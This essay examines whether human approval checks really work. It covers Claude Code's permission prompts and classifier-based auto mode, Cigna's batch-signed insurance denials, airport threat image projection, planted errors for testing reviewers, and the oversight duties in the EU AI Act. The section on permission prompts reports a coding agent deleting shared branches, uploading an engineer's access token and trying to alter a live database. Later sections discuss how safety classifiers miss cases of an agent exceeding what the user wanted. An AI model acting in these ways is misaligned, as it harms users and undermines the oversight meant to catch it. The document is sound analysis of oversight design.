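A lawyer certifies a brief once, at the end of the job, but other people have to approve a machine's work dozens or hundreds of times a day. Their employers can end up with a complete set of approvals and very little checking. This is a serious problem for compulsory checks, because software can require a click before it continues but can't detect whether the person read anything first.

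### Permission prompts

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's agent, Claude Code, deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

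Neither figure proves that users are careless. Suppose that five of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user reads them all and rejects the five, along with 25 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, with only about a one in seven chance of stopping at least one dangerous request. Both approve 97% of requests. A perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%.

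Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a programmer can have many reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach, and far fewer to reject a routine command. Measuring how many dangerous commands people let through requires showing them commands known to be dangerous.

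### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning as they see it again and again, usually without anything bad following.

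The decline could have other causes. Testers may have been tired by then, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised how late in the session each tester saw the command.

Testers already missed 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning of the session, so habituation during it can't explain most of the failures either. Some may have formed the habit in their ordinary work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their own code. The testers had little to lose (a low *L* in the formula for when a check is worthwhile), so a programmer whose own database was at risk might do better.

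Anthropic also tested an automated classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier's advantage is large, but Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so how often it blocks harmless actions also matters.

The experiment also suggests that a routine click might add little to an automatic check. Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, the testers stopped six. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were answering every request, and people who saw only the few that needed a decision might have paid more attention.

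### Fewer requests

Suppose a programmer gets 200 approval requests a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. That takes 50 minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the programmer will spend more than four hours reading over a working week to find one. Few people would keep this up, however sceptical they were.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and these rules were often so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Asking for approval too often can therefore leave people less protected than asking rarely.

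One remedy is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in the company's own use. In the example, that would leave 32 requests a day, or eight minutes of reading. If the sandbox removed only harmless requests, the programmer would find one dangerous command in every 40 minutes of reading instead of every four hours. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

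Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August, goes further. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because programmers can review and reverse such edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions go to the classifier. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

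In the company's earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

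In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Only the user knows what they meant, so whether they agreed seems a good question to keep for a human.

Anthropic also examined real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

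### Insurance denials signed in batches

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported on how the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx is a rule-based system, not a language model. Cigna's staff listed the diagnoses for which certain tests and treatments count as medically necessary. Software compares the procedure code on each claim with the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, to sign the denial.

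Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. According to internal documents obtained by reporters, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." Former employees said that doctors signed these batches of denials without seeing any patient records.

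Speed was important to the business case. Former executives said the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. It would have lost money on these denials if each review had cost a few hundred dollars.

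A fast denial can be right, as can a fast approval of a safe command. If the list is good, a doctor who opened the file would usually reach the same decision, but the list could be wrong about a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case, so more time does not guarantee a good check.

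### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna calls PxDx simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It says it uses the system for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of these claims, and that denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and patients who used an in-network provider should not normally get a bill. The company also says that the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

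Most of this is about how much harm a wrong denial does and how common denials are. That matters for judging the system as a whole, but it doesn't answer whether doctors checked the claims they signed. But elsewhere, when the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect".

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions. The patients argue that state law requires a licensed doctor, not a computer, to decide what is medically necessary, and that Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped the result. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. In its answer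 to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A rule for matching codes is an algorithm by the usual definition in computing, but the company is right that the system learns nothing from data.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits but let other parts of the suit continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The surviving parts are a claim that Cigna broke its duty to act in its members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost all their claims in that ruling. A fourth left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain.

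The court has not yet decided whether the patients suing Cigna can also sue on behalf of others. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to argue this point between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027. They are sharing evidence with a similar suit in Connecticut. By August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and several of its witnesses had testified, so the trial, which an earlier order set for November 2027, might establish how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

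### How a quota limits checking

Suppose a reviewer has six hours to approve 300 items, or 72 seconds per item. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check at most 72 items, or 24%, even if they spend no time on the others. If signing off each unchecked item takes ten seconds, they can properly check only 64, though the record will still show that a human approved all 300.

In general, a reviewer with *T* minutes, *N* items and a check that takes *c* minutes can check at most this share of them:

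**T / (N × c)**

An employer who sets *T* and *N* therefore limits how much anyone can check. Training could still help reviewers check faster or pick the right 64 items. But if all 300 items need a five-minute check, the checks take 25 hours, and even a sceptical reviewer can't finish them in six.

The table applies this calculation to some real caseloads, assuming six hours of reviewing a day, 20 days a month, and no other duties. ProPublica reports testimony that one medical director at another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases a year, while some at Cigna ruled on more than that in a month. One Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

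| Caseload | Time available per item | Share that a five-minute check could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in a day (example) | 72 seconds | 24% |
| 10,000 in a year (Aetna) | 8.6 minutes | All |
| 10,000 in a month (Cigna) | 43 seconds | 14% |
| 60,000 in a month (Cigna) | 7 seconds | 2.4% |

At 1.2 seconds each, the doctor in the last row would have spent only about an hour a day on these denials, so the workload did not require going quite that fast. But slowing down to seven seconds each would hardly have helped, because nobody can read a patient's file in that time.

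*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a reviewer who insisted on checking cases. She had been a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years. She handled individual cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about, which was different work from signing PxDx batches. She read studies and patients' records, and found errors. In one case, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction avoided a likely denial. She cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and says that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

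Day already had the scepticism that training is meant to produce, and she acted on it, but by her account checking put her job at risk. Cigna's productivity spreadsheets from early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a passage of the article republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for national health insurance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. Even an average can work as a target if managers compare people with it, because anyone who checks more carefully than usual will look slow.

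### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to cap the caseload. A reviewer who has six hours a day and spends five minutes on each item can check 72 items a day. The employer in the example would need five reviewers instead of one, or would have to accept a backlog growing by 228 items a day. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of about 104 doctors for two months.

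A proper review may still be affordable. If a doctor's time costs $3 a minute, a five-minute check adds $15 to a denial, compared with the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test. However, the insurer would also have to obtain the patient's records, which could cost more than the doctor's time. If the review then costs more than it saves, the insurer can go back to paying the claim. Employers and members would bear the cost of some unnecessary tests, but doctors wouldn't have to sign denials they hadn't properly reviewed.

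A minimum review time looks cheaper but is easier to get around. Software could keep the "deny" button inactive for a minute, but the doctor could spend that minute answering email, just as users can wait out the delays used in cognitive forcing. A minimum time also has to fit the quota. At two minutes each, 300 items would take ten hours, so a reviewer with six hours could finish only 180. Unless the employer lowers the target, staff will look for a way to bypass the timer. Removing rewards for speed may be more useful. The pharmacy chain Walgreens dropped measures of speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some pharmacists alleged that the measures could lead to dangerous mistakes.

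Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval in advance, but somebody still has to notice the mistake and have a reason to reverse it. A programmer who sees that the agent has broken the code can restore yesterday's version in seconds. Patients can appeal against a denial, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would do so after a PxDx review. If wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal than others, 95% of wrong denials would stand. As a doctor, van Terheyden knew that the test was justified, but it still took him months to prove it.

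Sampling works well when the same rule causes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a faulty entry in the list causes 20 wrong denials among 300. In two and a half hours, a doctor can thoroughly check 30 of the 300 chosen at random, with an 89% chance of including at least one of the 20. The company can then correct the entry and reopen every claim it affected. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases may pick the easy ones. Measuring whether reviewers are paying attention also requires cases with known errors. Sampling is much less useful for a coding agent about to delete a database, because a 10% sample would leave a 90% chance that nobody looked at the command before it ran.

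## Planted test images in airport X-ray screening

Airports use software called threat image projection (TIP) to test throughout the day whether X-ray screeners are paying attention. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners know that it does this, but not when.

Regulators in many countries require threat image projection (TIP), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In the European Union, screeners who detect too few of the planted images must take extra training, and the United States has a similar rule based on monthly scores. Britain regulates TIP for cabin baggage under its national aviation security programme, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, the contractor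 that supports it.

### From the planted gun to the score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the system worked at one European airport:

1. The screener logs in at the X-ray machine under their own user name, usually for about 20 minutes at a time.
2. In about 2.9% of bags, the software adds a threat from a library of about 1,000 images, at a random position.
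3. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button.
4. The software immediately shows whether it planted a threat in that bag. If it did, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fake item. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.
5. The software records a hit if the screener detected the planted threat and a miss if they didn't.

The second inspection in step 4 matters because a bag with a planted gun could also contain a real knife.

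### Why people miss rare things

Most screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group in which participants searched simulated luggage for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

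Telling people how rare the targets are does not prevent this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. One group did two blocks of 80 images in which half of the cells were cancerous, then 12 blocks in which 10% were. The researchers announced the percentage before every block. In the 10% blocks, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote among seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

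Professionals also miss a higher percentage of targets in real work when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during ordinary screening.

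*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "nothing there", but they could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were common. Answering "nothing there" more often is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but dangerous if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is with bombs. Time limits did not reliably change this tendency, but in a luggage task reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), people detected threats less well with five seconds per bag than with ten.

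### What planting does to detection

Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that the only one that worked was giving people bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

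Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra targets through a search task, as threat image projection (TIP) does in X-ray screening. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 real trials and pointed each one out afterwards, students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without planting. False alarms did not increase significantly. In another experiment, planting helped even without feedback, though mainly for the type of target planted most often.

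The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When they planted only Ts, students became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had been seeing most, which may explain why. Planting may also help less in airports, because about one bag in 34 there contains a planted target, compared with a quarter of the students' trials.

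Epping and colleagues tested a related idea on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Among the other images, 20% of the cells were always cancerous. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Neither this study nor Becker's limited the time per image, so they can't show whether planting test images still helps people in a hurry.

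There is less evidence from airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not, but the adopters may have differed in other ways. American TIP data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case, though that is a harder comparison than doing nothing.

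### When checking never finds anything

Better AI models create the same problem for the people who review their output. Suppose a check catches four out of five errors. If one output in 20 is wrong, someone who checks 50 outputs has an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in 100 is wrong, the chance falls to 33%. At ten minutes each, those 50 checks take more than eight hours.

In the blog post *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Michael Rowe (2026) argues that telling students to verify everything can backfire. He thinks institutions hope that students will learn to distrust AI by repeatedly catching its mistakes. He says this worked when mistakes were frequent and crude, but the remaining ones are rare and plausible, so students who check usually find nothing and trust the tool a little more. Overlooking a mistake has the same effect, because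 the answer looks correct to them.

Meanwhile, every check takes effort. Rowe calls this an "extinction schedule", meaning that a habit fades once it stops being rewarded. He would rather teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently, and have them practise where checking is rewarded.

Rowe offers no data, but the analysis by Caruso and colleagues fits his argument. The shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

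There are two reasons to think Rowe overstates the danger. First, people are partly right to trust a better model more. If the true error rate falls from 5% to 1%, someone who lowers their estimate to match has learned something true. Second, habits can continue after they stop being rewarded, at least for a while. The Berlin students who had met one early failure kept checking while their trust returned. Rowe is most persuasive about errors that students can't recognise, because a student who overlooks every error will conclude that there are none, however often they check.

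Planted errors could provide the missing reward for checking. If an employer adds four planted errors to the one real error in every 100 outputs, a reviewer who rechecks 50 outputs has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. The employer can also point out the planted errors that the reviewer missed, whereas nobody may ever notice a missed real error. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, planting errors raises *p*, the chance that an output contains an error, and a score that somebody reads raises *L*, the reviewer's stake, but the check takes just as long.

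### Estimating how many errors get through

Planting errors also measures how well reviewers check, which a record of approvals can't do. If an employer plants 20 errors among 1,000 AI outputs and the reviewer catches 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The estimate is rough because so few errors were planted, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the outputs also contain ten real errors, the reviewer will miss about three at the estimated rate, about five at the low end of the interval, and one or two at the high end.

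In practice, the employer wouldn't know that there were ten real errors, but could estimate this from the number the reviewer found:

**estimated real errors = real errors found / catch rate on planted errors**

If the reviewer found seven real errors and the catch rate is 70%, the estimated total is 7/0.7 = 10, so the reviewer missed an estimated three. If 200 errors were planted and the reviewer caught 140, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 63% to 76%, but few employers would want that many planted errors in their work.

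All of this holds only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, they will miss six of the ten real errors instead of the expected three. The difference could easily be that large. In the experiment with emissions tables, people caught most spelling errors, such as confused digits, but missed most errors that required knowledge of accounting rules. An employer who planted only wrong digits would overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

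Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, along with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted-image scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

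Some of the planted images are too easy to spot. Screeners in Riz à Porta's study thought that about a third had visible flaws or looked unrealistic. Screeners also detected a larger share of the images as the four years went on, either because they had improved or because they had seen the same images before.

Realistic errors may be harder to create for AI output, because nobody has a full list of the ways it goes wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how these compare with the errors in real papers. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions from the papers. An employer could start with errors that staff or customers found in earlier outputs, but those would exclude kinds that nobody had noticed. Becker's experiments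 suggest that planting the known kinds would do little to help staff catch the others.

### Planted errors in the review of AI output

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, to test the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. It cites TIP as a precedent, along with medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results regulators already know but withhold. AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic also planted errors when it showed dangerous commands to hired testers, but it did so to measure their attention, not to improve it.

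In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but did not say that they had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

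The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. So they missed more than half of the errors, even though they had been explicitly told to verify the scores and had already watched and scored the same videos.

Dong and colleagues did not compare these experts with a group that saw no planted errors, and did not tell the experts afterwards which ones they had missed. Their study therefore measures checking, but not whether planting errors improves it. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether reviewers of AI output catch more real errors when their employer also plants some.

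### Lost time, resentment and errors left behind

Planted errors take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones. Spending ten minutes on each of 20 planted errors would take 200 minutes, which would cost £200 on the quiet day and £1,200 at the deadline in the earlier example. If planting raised the catch rate by 7.6 percentage points, as in Becker's eye-tracking experiment, it would save about £760 on ten real errors at £1,000 each. That would make it worthwhile on the quiet day but not at the deadline. Revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer flags it could cut the time to two minutes each and the cost at the deadline to £240. But the gain might be smaller, since planted errors would make up only 2% of the outputs.

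An employer also has to reduce the quota to allow time for the tests. A reviewer who has 72 seconds for a check that takes five minutes will miss most planted errors, and the score will then reflect the caseload more than the reviewer's ability. The score would still be useful to a manager who had assumed the approvals were reliable.

Reviewers may resent being tested, particularly if their pay or job depends on the result. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. But according to Becker and colleagues, screeners have said that the images make the work more engaging. Scoring individuals fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 planted images per person to separate better screeners from worse ones even moderately well, and an average of 214 to reach the reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for someone.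 A reviewer's result on 20 planted errors is far too uncertain to justify discipline, although an employer could combine a whole team's results to judge whether its checks work.

Keeping the tests secret is harder to justify than running them. Airport screeners know that any bag may contain a planted threat, which gives them a reason to inspect every bag. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the scores may be too high. This is mainly a problem if reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones, because otherwise they have to be just as careful with both.

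The most serious danger is that a planted error stays in the finished work. A false dose planted in a patient's notes could harm the patient, whereas a fake gun exists only on the screen. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that gave students fluent but false replies, not marked as false, when they wrote poor instructions for a chatbot. A student who did not notice could keep believing the reply unless somebody corrected it later.

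Employers can avoid most of this risk by planting errors only in a copy. The software would list the planted errors, show the reviewer any they missed, and release only the original with the reviewer's corrections of real errors. Planting errors is unsuitable where people act on an output as soon as they read it, as a doctor might in an emergency.

Even then, a reviewer who has just found the planted error may assume that the rest is correct. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports. If screeners only ever see planted threats, they may think a bag is safe once the software shows that it planted nothing there. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects, and a reviewer who catches a planted error in a report needs to reread the report with that error removed.

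## The EU AI Act: a duty to train and a duty to design

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, contains both remedies. Article 4 covers training people who work with AI, and Article 14 covers designing AI systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 covers whom an organisation assigns to that oversight. Of the three, only Article 4 applies as of December 2026, and legislators weakened it in July.

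The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

### Article 4: training

Article 4 has applied to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system since 2 February 2025. It first required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Since 27 July 2026 it has only required measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and providers and deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Osborne Clarke, an international law firm, prints both versions together in *Amendments made to the AI Act by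 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The change came from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. The reasons given in its preamble are that strict literacy duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission and national governments must now help organisations with training, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

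The new wording may change less in practice than it seems. Even under the old version, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* said that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, although it added that having staff read the instructions might not be enough. The new version drops the word "sufficient", which gave an authority a standard for judging a course. Neither version requires evidence that trained staff check more or make fewer errors. An exercise with a real failure, like the ones in Berlin, would count as a measure under Article 4, but half an hour of slides probably would too.

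Enforcement of Article 4 is weak and varies by country. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4, and the Omnibus did not add it. National market surveillance authorities, which police the Act, can still use non-financial powers. According to a National Law Review article from before the Omnibus, member states can also set their own penalties, a person harmed by a breach may be able to sue, and supervision of Article 4 would begin on 3 August 2026.

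### Article 14: design

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers must design such a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

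- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The point about automation bias is unusual because it turns a finding from psychology into a design rule. But it requires only awareness, and teaching people about the bias prevented only some of their errors in the flight simulators. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of just requiring awareness of it.

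A provider might try to address this point with a permanent on-screen notice. That would be cheap but, judging by the "Verify" prompt in the same simulator, nearly useless. I doubt it would be enough, because the article begins by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively".

Article 14 requires a check of the output only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because pairs who monitored the simulator together did no better than individuals. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

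### Article 26: the people in charge

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act.

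This requirement goes further than Article 4, because a trained employee without authority does not satisfy it. However, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organisation chart proves they have human oversight.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For recruitment tools and the other uses in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will apply.

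| | Who owes it | State in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | Mostly national authorities; no EU-wide fine |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | National authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
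| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates as Article 14 | Mostly national authorities; same maximum fines |

With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For example, if the maker of a large language model sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would normally supervise the maker, and a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer that used the tool.

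Many existing tools will be exempt for longer. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to a high-risk system lawfully put on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a 2027 ranking tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the design had not changed significantly. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most tools, but it gives providers a reason to delay redesigning the screen. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

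### Two hundred applications by six o'clock

Suppose a recruiter receives an AI ranking of 200 job applications at one o'clock and has to send a shortlist of 20 by six. Reading an application properly takes six minutes, so the recruiter can read 50 in that time. Reading the top 20 takes two hours and may reveal candidates the tool has overrated. The remaining three hours are enough for 30 of the other 180. If the tool has wrongly placed five strong candidates among those 180, a random 30 will include fewer than one of them on average.

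In December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies. The employer has to do something to support the recruiter's AI literacy, and the provider has the same duty towards its own staff. A good course would help somewhat, although it would not give the recruiter more than three hours. A recruiter who knew that such tools can misjudge unfamiliar qualifications, as the dashboard in Graz did, could use those hours on applicants with such qualifications instead of picking at random.

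Suppose all three articles applied. Under Article 14, the provider would have to explain how to interpret the ranking, make its known weaknesses clear and let the recruiter overrule it. A conscientious provider might show the relevant passage of each application beside the score it affected, although Article 14 does not require that particular display. If that cut a proper check from six minutes to two, the recruiter could check 150 applications before six o'clock. This would be a large improvement, but checking all 200 would still take six hours and 40 minutes.

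Under Article 26, the employer would have to choose a recruiter who was competent, trained and allowed to depart from the ranking. It would also have to tell the applicants that it was using the system.

None of the three articles mentions time, but Article 26 might secure it in two ways. An authority could decide that "necessary support" includes enough hours to do the job. That seems to me the natural reading, since an overseer who has to leave three quarters of the applications unread doesn't have the support the job needs. Or the provider could set a minimum review time in its instructions, which the employer must follow. The Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures, including any the employer must carry out. But a provider that advertises how many hours its tool saves has little reason to tell customers to spend 20 hours reading.

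An employer would probably respond by citing the next paragraph of Article 26, which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. That freedom is for implementing the oversight measures, so I don't think it lets an employer make those measures impossible to carry out, but it does make the outcome of a dispute harder to predict.

Official guidance could settle this before December 2027, since the Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) already recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". But it is not a legal interpretation, and an employer can ignore it.

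### Green's objection: oversight that exists on paper

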